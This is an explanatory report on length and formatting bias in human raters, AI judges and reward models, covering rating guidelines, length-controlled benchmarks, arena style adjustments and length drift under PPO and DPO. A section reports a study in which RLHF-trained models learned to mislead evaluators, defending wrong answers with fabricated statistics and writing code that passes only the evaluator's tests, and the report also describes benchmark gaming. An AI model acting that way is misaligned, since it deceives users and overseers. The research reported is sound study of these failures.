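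*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept this format and extended it to new tasks. It collected over 40,000 comparisons in general conversation, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The science raters had relevant degrees, and the programming raters had worked as software engineers. Each rater gave a reason of 10 to 50 words, in one or two sentences. Raters could search the web to check facts but couldn't use language models.

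For programming, raters also considered whether the code had enough comments to be readable. Comments make code longer without changing what it does, but people who maintain the code may need them.

The new data also showed that ratings can depend on who gives them. Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, science and programming tasks, and they most often called one answer "better". A different company, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters, who more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced answers of more similar quality. If training explains the difference, raters with much the same written guidelines can still mean different things by "better".

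### Choosing a rating format

Separate scores help a developer see why an answer did badly, and incoherence needs a different fix from incorrectness. But they don't necessarily make a better reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The difference is small, and RewardBench isn't designed to measure concision. A sensible compromise is to train on an overall verdict and collect separate scores on a smaller sample, to check which qualities raters reward in their overall verdicts.

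Scores also take less work than comparisons when there are many answers. Ten answers need ten sets of scores but 45 pairwise comparisons. A score on a described scale can also mean the same thing for different prompts, whereas a comparison only places one answer above another. But scores can hide small differences between answers of similar quality. Wang and colleagues found that the best reward model trained on scores and the best one trained on comparisons did almost equally well, at 93.0 and 92.7. Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons raised the result to 93.7.

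In one experiment with that combined approach, the researchers slightly adjusted the resulting reward model and used it to train Llama 3.1 70B with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The trained model's score on a benchmark that corrects for length also rose, from 38 to 58, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. But an AI judge gave those scores, and the experiment doesn't show whether the answers could have been shorter without losing anything.

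Whatever the format, raters should judge correctness before concision, or they may reward an answer for leaving out a warning. But an order of priority doesn't settle every case. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. One summary covers more of her situation but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

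OpenAI's rules for evaluating InstructGPT were more explicit about such conflicts. Raters could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless if the stakes were low. A similar rule could have raters choose the more concise of two answers that are equally correct and complete.

Descriptions of individual scores make a scale less dependent on each rater's own standards. Raters also need examples near the difficult boundaries, because one extra sentence is harder to judge than a page of rambling. In HelpSteer2, the researchers clarified difficult cases and tightened quality control, and agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39 before the final filtering. They made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much the clarifications contributed. Discussion also seems to help. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of summary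 comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

A written reason can reveal that a rater chose an answer for its headings or overlooked an error. Written reasons have been less useful as training material. When Wang and colleagues trained models to write out the raters' reasons and then name the better answer, the best version that included the reasons' details scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers had fewer than 7,000 training examples, and raters wrote their reasons freely, so more structured reasons might work better. A rater can also choose by impression and think of a respectable reason afterwards, which is harder if the instructions require the rater to point to a particular sentence.

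Instructions differ on whether raters may call two answers equally good. NVIDIA's researchers ruled out ties because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences, while InstructGPT's instructions encouraged ties. If raters have to choose between equally good answers, some may fall back on length or appearance.

Both teams removed many of the close cases before training. InstructGPT's researchers dropped the ties, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. For concision in particular, allowing ties seems safer, since a developer can discard a tie but can't easily identify a forced choice that reflected no real preference.

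### A sample instruction for concision

The following untested instruction illustrates these choices. Raters see two answers to the same question, score each one, and compare them.

Instructions for judging concision could, for example, specify that the reader is an adult who can cook but has never boiled an egg. The rater first checks both answers for errors and for missing information that this reader needs. If one answer is clearly better in these respects, the rater chooses it and stops. If both have serious problems, the rater marks them as unsuitable and stops. Otherwise, the rater underlines anything that could be deleted without making the answer less useful to this reader, but does not count words or underline any definition, condition or warning the reader needs. Each answer scores 0 if most of it could go, 2 if one or two sentences could go, and 4 if nothing of substance could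 go, with 1 and 3 for cases in between. The rater then chooses the answer with less needless content, or "equally concise" if there is no real difference. Finally, the rater copies the longest underlined passage and explains in one sentence why the reader does not need it, or writes "none" if nothing was underlined. For the question "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", the answer "Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it there for ten minutes" scores 4. The same answer scores 2 if it begins with "Eggs are a popular breakfast" and ends with "Enjoy your breakfast!" The answer "Ten minutes" is not scored for concision, because the reader does not know when to start timing.

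Unlike on HelpSteer's verbosity scale, a higher score on this scale is always better, because only correct and complete answers can receive a high score. The third example is meant to stop raters from treating the shortest answer as the most concise. Naming the reader removes one source of disagreement, though in a real project someone would have to write a suitable description of the reader for each kind of question.

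Before using the instruction at scale, a developer could give the same 100 pairs of answers to several raters and compare the passages they underline. If some raters underline every safety warning and others underline none, another worked example may help more than a longer definition. The developer could also include some pairs in which the more complete answer is longer and some in which it is shorter, to identify raters who skip the first step and choose the shorter answer in both cases.

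## Do people and AI judges favour long and heavily formatted answers?

People and AI judges often choose the longer of two answers, but this doesn't prove that they are biased, because longer answers often contain more that the reader can use. For example, the 37-word answer about undoing a Git commit is better than the four-word command. If a rater chooses the longer answer, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they thought carefully or always choose the longer one. To detect a length bias, researchers have to work out how the same raters would choose between answers that differed in length but not in substance.

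In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that longer answers generally won more often when GPT-4 was the judge. They had GPT-4 answer 805 questions at five different lengths, then compare each answer with one it had written without a word limit. The unrestricted answers averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of the comparisons, those of about 355 words won 47%, and those of about 708 words won 71%. At 913 words, the win rate fell to 67%. The rise could come from a bias towards length, from useful content in the longer answers, or from both.

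### Desirability and amount of information

Hu and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting an answer's appeal into two parts:

appeal = desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers estimated it with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information the answer adds to the question.

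The researchers then tried to vary one part while keeping the other steady. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the original's 50%. Illogical, biased and toxic answers with about the same information mass as the original also lost. GPT-4's answers won 16% of comparisons when the researchers asked it for only the most crucial points, and 66% when they asked for comprehensive detail.

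People also preferred the detailed answers. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 technology professionals and researchers, who preferred the detailed answers in 62% of comparisons and the concise ones in 11%. They chose the concise answers even less often than the AI judge did. The concise answers may have left out things readers wanted, so the result doesn't show that people like padding.

The split explains why judges prefer detailed answers to repetitive ones, but it can't separate useful information from needless information. A paragraph on storing eggs adds to the information mass whether or not the cook wants it. The researchers also assumed that the two parts add up, but their experiments show only that each part matters.

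### Adding style to a model of votes

Another approach extends the length correction that OpenAI's researchers applied to summaries. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each surface feature:

P(A wins) = σ(a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)

As before, a and b are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers. Each d is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold type, and each g is the effect that the regression estimates for that feature.

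The regression can separate style from strength because the same model appears in many comparisons. Suppose a model wins 60% of the comparisons where it uses much more bold type than its opponent, and 50% of the others. If the questions and opponents are similar, the regression attributes the difference to bold type. Its estimate of the model's strength then reflects how often the model would win with equal formatting.

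Researchers usually divide each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, to make features comparable. Each standard deviation then multiplies the odds of winning by e^g, where g is the feature's coefficient. If g = 0.174, one standard deviation raises the odds by 19%, which lifts an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

The best-known use of this method is on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, described a ranking that controls for length and for Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. These controls changed the ranking, and LMSYS concluded that style strongly affects a model's position. It offered this as an explanation for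 why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena cautioned that the analysis was still observational, so a positive tone might just tend to go with better answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

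AlpacaEval, an automatic test, applies a similar correction to its AI judge. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The test's designers at first made no correction for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that a model could raise its win rate a lot just by writing more.

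Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(s + c × tanh(d / SD) + t)

Here s is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length and SD is its standard deviation. Each extra stretch of text adds less because tanh flattens out. The value of tanh is 0.76 when d is one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and almost 1 at three.

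To get the corrected score, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose s is −0.5, c is 1, t is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge picks the model's answer 56% of the time, but the corrected figure is 38%.

The correction made the test much less sensitive to requests for longer or shorter answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The correction also moved a GPT-4 version with fairly short answers up 20 places in the ranking and Guanaco 13B, an open model, down 12.

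The correction also brought the ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. A resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that either ranking identifies the best answers, because Arena's users may themselves respond to surface features, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledged.

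Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only some of the strongest ones intact. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Penalising large length effects in the regression reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Hu and colleagues objected that the corrected scores were far from people's actual choices. They preferred to compare each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word band, such as 200 to 400 words. Their data, rounded here, allow both comparisons:

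| GPT-4's instructions | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | People, original references | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16% | 35% | 11% | 30% |
| Be detailed | 66% | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70% | 49% | 67% | 59% |

The objection is right that the raw scores are closer to people's choices when the lengths differ. But length control is meant to estimate choices between answers of equal length, and the last column is a better test of that. In that column, the length-controlled score is closer to people's choices than the raw score in all three rows, though it is still ten points too low in the third.

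It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but researchers still use the idea behind its length correction. For example, DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the correction and uses a regression to compare how accurate image-reading models would be if their answers were equally long.

### Votes in the French arena

The most detailed recent evidence about people comes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government launched in 2024. Users compare answers from two anonymous models, continue the conversation if they wish, and vote for one model or declare a tie. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed the French-language votes, excluding ties. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. They measured only the text that users could see when they voted, because some conversations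 continued afterwards.

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose with each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
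| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |

The middle column gives the study's main result for bold type, which has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 22%. The last column is based on a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes, where the figure for bold type is 20% before the last adjustment.

The estimates shrink from left to right because bold type, headings, lists and length tend to occur together. When an answer with all four wins, the regression divides the credit among whichever of them it includes. The estimate for any one feature is therefore less reliable than the general finding that winning answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted.

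The effect of length also depended on how long the answers already were. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This could be because short answers often lack something useful, or because a preference for length itself weakens as answers get longer.

Readability formulas added little, but they are a poor measure of clarity, and two of the three were designed for English. Vocabulary variety mattered more. Each standard deviation increase in the share of different words within a moving 50-word window went with 17% higher odds. The researchers warn that a high share may just reflect a topic's technical terms.

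Adjusting for style changed some models' rankings substantially. When the researchers controlled for formatting alone, Mistral Large, a French model with heavily formatted answers, fell from third place to 24th. When they controlled for all the style features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Compar:IA corrects for style by default on its public leaderboard, and on 27 July 2026 the correction moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. Arena's data for July 2026 also still includes style-controlled rankings.

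### What the adjustment can't show about cause

The French results fit two explanations. Bold type may sway users whatever the answer says, and the adjustment would then remove a bias. But stronger models may also organise their answers better, so the adjustment would remove part of what makes those answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributes.

Some of their results suggest that formatting helps readers. Answers with code blocks had higher odds of winning when users asked for code, but lower odds when they asked for a piece of writing. Answers with bold type had higher odds for summaries and advice, but not clearly for translations, where bold type has little use. These comparisons are rough because a program sorted the questions by keyword and nobody checked its accuracy.

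Before adjustment for length and language, bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. Voters may rely on formatting when they know little else about a model. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may have seen better answers, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

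The researchers also compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, and the adjusted rankings agreed with them no better than the raw ranking did. In the broadest comparison, of 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The differences are too uncertain to show that the adjustment made the ranking worse, and tests of mathematics or science don't measure how well an answer is written. But the results give no reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

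As with OpenAI's summaries, adjusting for length can remove the advantage an answer gains from useful additions, such as a necessary warning. And a regression may not remove a bias if it omits the feature responsible, such as a confident tone. To measure the effect of formatting, researchers would have to randomly show people the same content with or without it. Such an experiment is much cheaper to run on AI judges.

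### How do AI judges compare with people?

In an early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared AI judges with human raters. They first had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The researchers noted that this did not prove bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

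They then gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 pairs of conversations that people had already compared, and defined verbosity bias as

(share of disagreements when people chose the shorter answer) − (share of disagreements when people chose the longer one)

A judge whose errors are unrelated to length should score about zero. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43, so both disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

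Noise in the human choices could explain part of these scores. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 70% of pairs and people choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of length. A perfect judge would then disagree with 37% of people's choices of the shorter answer but only 10% of their choices of the longer one, so it would score 0.27 with no bias. The dataset had only one human judgement per pair, so the researchers couldn't measure this noise. The gap between the two models is more informative, because both were compared with the same human choices.

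*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) came closer to holding content fixed. It tested five AI judges between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The length test used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one was meant to elaborate on the shorter without adding facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. For the formatting test, Soumik showed the judges 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, each pair in both orders.

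Each score is the share of choices for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall preference. The last column shows how often each judge chose Markdown on the 30 formatting pairs that two people also judged.

| Judge | Length score | Formatting score | Chose Markdown on 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
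| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

The judges differed more over length than over formatting. Three clearly favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones. Claude's score amounts to a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. It also changed with the instructions, rising to +0.06 when Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before choosing. GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26.

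To check whether judges that prefer concise answers also reward missing content, Soumik added 25 pairs in which he had cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length. Claude chose the complete answer every time, and the other four judges did so in at least 88% of cases. All five could recognise a large omission, but the test doesn't show whether they would notice a single missing warning.

The length test has its own weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs and was also one of the judges. In 16 of the 50 pairs, its "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but they are not examples of a good answer with padding added.

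The preference for formatting was stronger and more consistent. Four of the five judges clearly favoured Markdown, especially for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists may help. They favoured it less for creative writing, and Claude showed no preference there. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's overall formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but didn't remove the preference.

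The models' preference for Markdown seems to go beyond what readers want. The two human annotators chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time, well below the rates for both Gemini models and Claude. Llama chose it 73% of the time, but this understates its preference, because it declared ties in about a quarter of the pairs and chose plain prose in only 3%. GPT-4o's rate was close to the human average.

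However, two people and 30 pairs are a very small sample. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and he excluded a third who had picked the first answer every time. The remaining two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Their choices are reasonable evidence that neither strongly preferred Markdown, but they don't establish how often readers in general would choose it. The French voters did favour formatted answers, but they were comparing answers with different content, so their votes don't establish this either.

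## Why can a slight preference for length produce much longer answers?

A model trained on raters' choices can end up writing much longer answers even if the raters pick the longer of two equally good answers only 55% of the time. This happens because training raises the raters' odds to a power, which can be large.

### From a 55% preference to 128 extra tokens

Suppose the reward for an answer is

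r = quality + a × length

where length is in tokens and a is the reward for each extra token. If an answer that is 100 tokens longer but no better wins 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap in reward at 0.2, so a is 0.002.

The best policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, an extra 100 tokens therefore multiply an answer's relative probability by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. Raters favoured the longer answer by odds of only 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1. The factor of 7.4 is those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 here.

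To find the change in average length, suppose that the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that length is independent of quality. Quality then has no effect on the distribution of lengths, and the probability of length L under the best policy is proportional to

exp(−(L − m)² / (2s²)) × exp(aL/β)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

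exp(−(L − (m + as²/β))² / (2s²))

This is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as before and a mean that is higher by a × s² / β.

If the starting model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, each extra token earns 0.002 points of reward, and the penalty for departing from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, the average length increases by 0.002 × 80² / 0.1 = 128 tokens. The new average is 328 tokens, which only about 5% of the starting model's answers exceeded. The penalty doesn't prevent this increase because the extra length earns an average of 0.26 points of reward per answer and adds only 0.13 to the penalty.

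Halving β doubles the increase to 256 tokens, while raising β to 1 cuts it to 13. The spread of lengths matters even more, because the increase is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 20 tokens instead of 80, the average would rise by just 8 tokens, since the starting model would rarely write the long answers that training favours.

### When the assumptions fail

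Real answer lengths don't follow a normal distribution. They can't be negative, and a few answers are usually very long. In one of Anthropic's preference datasets, for example, Park and colleagues found that the preferred answers had a median length of 57 tokens but a mean of 80. A gamma distribution is a common model for data skewed like this. With the same starting mean and standard deviation as before, it gives an average of 556 tokens after training, compared with 328 for the normal distribution. If β were 0.064 or lower, the average would grow without limit unless answer length were capped.

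Length and quality may also go together. If they do, training for quality makes answers longer even when a is zero. When both are normally distributed, the increase becomes

(a × s² + c) / β

where c is the covariance of length and quality. If quality has a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.1 with length, c is 8, which adds another 80 tokens. These tokens come from selecting better answers, not from a bias. A correlation of −0.16 would instead cancel the effect of the bias completely. The growth in length therefore doesn't reveal how biased a reward model is, unless one also knows how length and quality are related.

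The reward for added length may also change as answers get longer. When GPT-4 judged its own answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the win rate rose with length up to about 700 words and then fell. A reward model that had learned this pattern would limit the growth in answer length, but a reward model can also keep rewarding length beyond the range in which raters expressed a preference.

Finally, real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. Developers stop early, and one network has to handle every prompt, so it can't adjust the distribution of lengths for each prompt separately. The formula therefore helps explain what drives the growth but doesn't predict how much longer a particular model's answers will become.

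### Length in three PPO experiments

OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2020 that their trained models wrote longer summaries. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the apparent progress from training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human preferences. Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD has conversations in which a model was instructed to write a better and a worse answer, so no rater was involved.

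| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored only 0.02 points higher after training, while the overall reward rose by 0.82, so nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. These estimates are shaky because few WebGPT or Stack answers from before and after training fell in the same bands. A run with a stronger penalty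 had more overlap, and length still explained 85% of the gain on WebGPT.

As with OpenAI's summaries, some of the extra length may have been useful, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledged. Length explained the least on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

Part of the exaggeration happened in the reward model, before PPO began. On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in only 56% of pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. Where its confidence was high, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the high-confidence pairs it got wrong. A small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer won may have taught it to score longer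 answers higher everywhere.

### A reward for length alone

The last two rows of the table compare the learned reward with one that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest at a target length, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AI judges then compared the trained models with the starting models on 500 prompts per setting. Training on length alone did about as well as training on human or synthetic preferences.

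A preference for longer answers among the judges can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained on the learned reward, and won almost as often. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48%. They suggested that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the trained model had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the answers were longer but the win rate fell to 53%.

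In the experiment, AI-judged win rates did not distinguish the learned reward models from a formula that counts tokens, but the models may still have learned something besides length.

### Which countermeasures helped?

Singhal and colleagues tried seven countermeasures. The table shows the five that have results in at least two settings. For each, it gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, as judged by AI. A win rate below 50% means the judges preferred standard PPO.

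| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Penalty β three times as large | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled during training | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Training pairs balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra pairs with off-topic answers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Easy training pairs removed | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

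The derivation implies that tripling β should cut the added length to a third. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20. But on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, so factors outside the formula, such as the length limit, mattered too.

Balancing gave the best single result. The researchers removed pairs until, for every difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the trained model's answers were then shorter than the starting model's, and the judges still preferred them to standard PPO's. But on RLCD the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing, and on WebGPT its accuracy dropped to 53%, barely better than guessing.

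The off-topic pairs taught the reward model to prefer a relevant answer, even a rejected one, to an answer written for a different prompt. They also roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, without making the reward model less accurate, although they weren't designed to address length.

The last method in the table tried to remove easy examples that might be teaching the reward model to favor longer answers. It kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the data. This shortened answers on WebGPT and Stack, but the judges preferred standard PPO on both, and the reward model became less accurate in all three settings.

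Penalising length, or skipping updates on long answers, often made training fail altogether. No method worked well in all three settings. The win rates may understate the benefits of shorter answers if the judges favour length.

### Drift without a separate reward model

The same growth occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. In the two datasets that Park and colleagues used, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries. When they trained 2.8-billion-parameter models at three values of β, smaller values led to longer answers, as the derivation predicts.

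To find the source of the drift, researchers calculated the implicit reward, β log(p(y)/q(y)), for answers from the preference data and for the trained models' own answers. In the preference data, the reward had little or no correlation with length. In the models' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. Developers would naturally check the preference data, where the bias was nearly undetectable.

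DPO can amplify a slight preference for length because it only compares the two answers in each pair. The data doesn't directly fix the probability of a much longer answer that appears in no pair, so the preference can grow stronger outside the data. In the dialogue runs, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at about the same point, and further training made answers longer without raising the win rate. When the researchers added a length term to the objective, the win rate kept improving, which suggests that the early growth in length had interfered with learning other qualities.

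### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

The same amplification can apply to any feature that helps an answer win comparisons, including a confident, orderly argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes models more correct or only more convincing.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

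The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. They trained one on people's judgments of arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Arena. They rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
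|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't distort the result. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

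Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. A lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, its answers were correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

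The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it defended the same option throughout and invented more persuasive evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. A reader with three minutes may therefore mistake a clear, orderly argument for a correct one.

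Training had the opposite effect on programs. The trained model's incorrect code was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on simple tests, which training had prepared the code to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, against 58% for the original model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. If the reward depends only on a quick check, training can make answers less clear as easily as it can make them more polished.

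The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were difficult ones on which evaluators already made many mistakes. The researchers didn't vary style while keeping the argument fixed, so they can't say how much of the effect came from tone, structure or invented evidence. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors.

### The Llama 4 variant on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. The company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' newsletter analysis *Llama 4*, listed a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Meta released a different version to developers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth after correction for style. The released version later entered the ranking at 32nd.

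LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version and changed its rules. It said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder described the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, by the German technology publisher Heise, Meta replied that it had used a chat-optimised version and was testing several. Heise noted that the arena's rules at the time did not expressly forbid custom versions.

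The Decoder inferred from the style of the answers that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark. LMArena's description makes this more plausible, but the published answers don't show what data or reward Meta used. The answers may have become longer and livelier because Meta asked for those qualities, or because a reward model scored them higher without anyone intending it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He was referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks, not to style, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

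It is also unclear how much of the experimental version's success came from length and formatting. The style correction moved it down only three places, while the released version ranked 30 places lower. The correction may have missed features such as tone, or the two versions may have differed in substance. Ranks also exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

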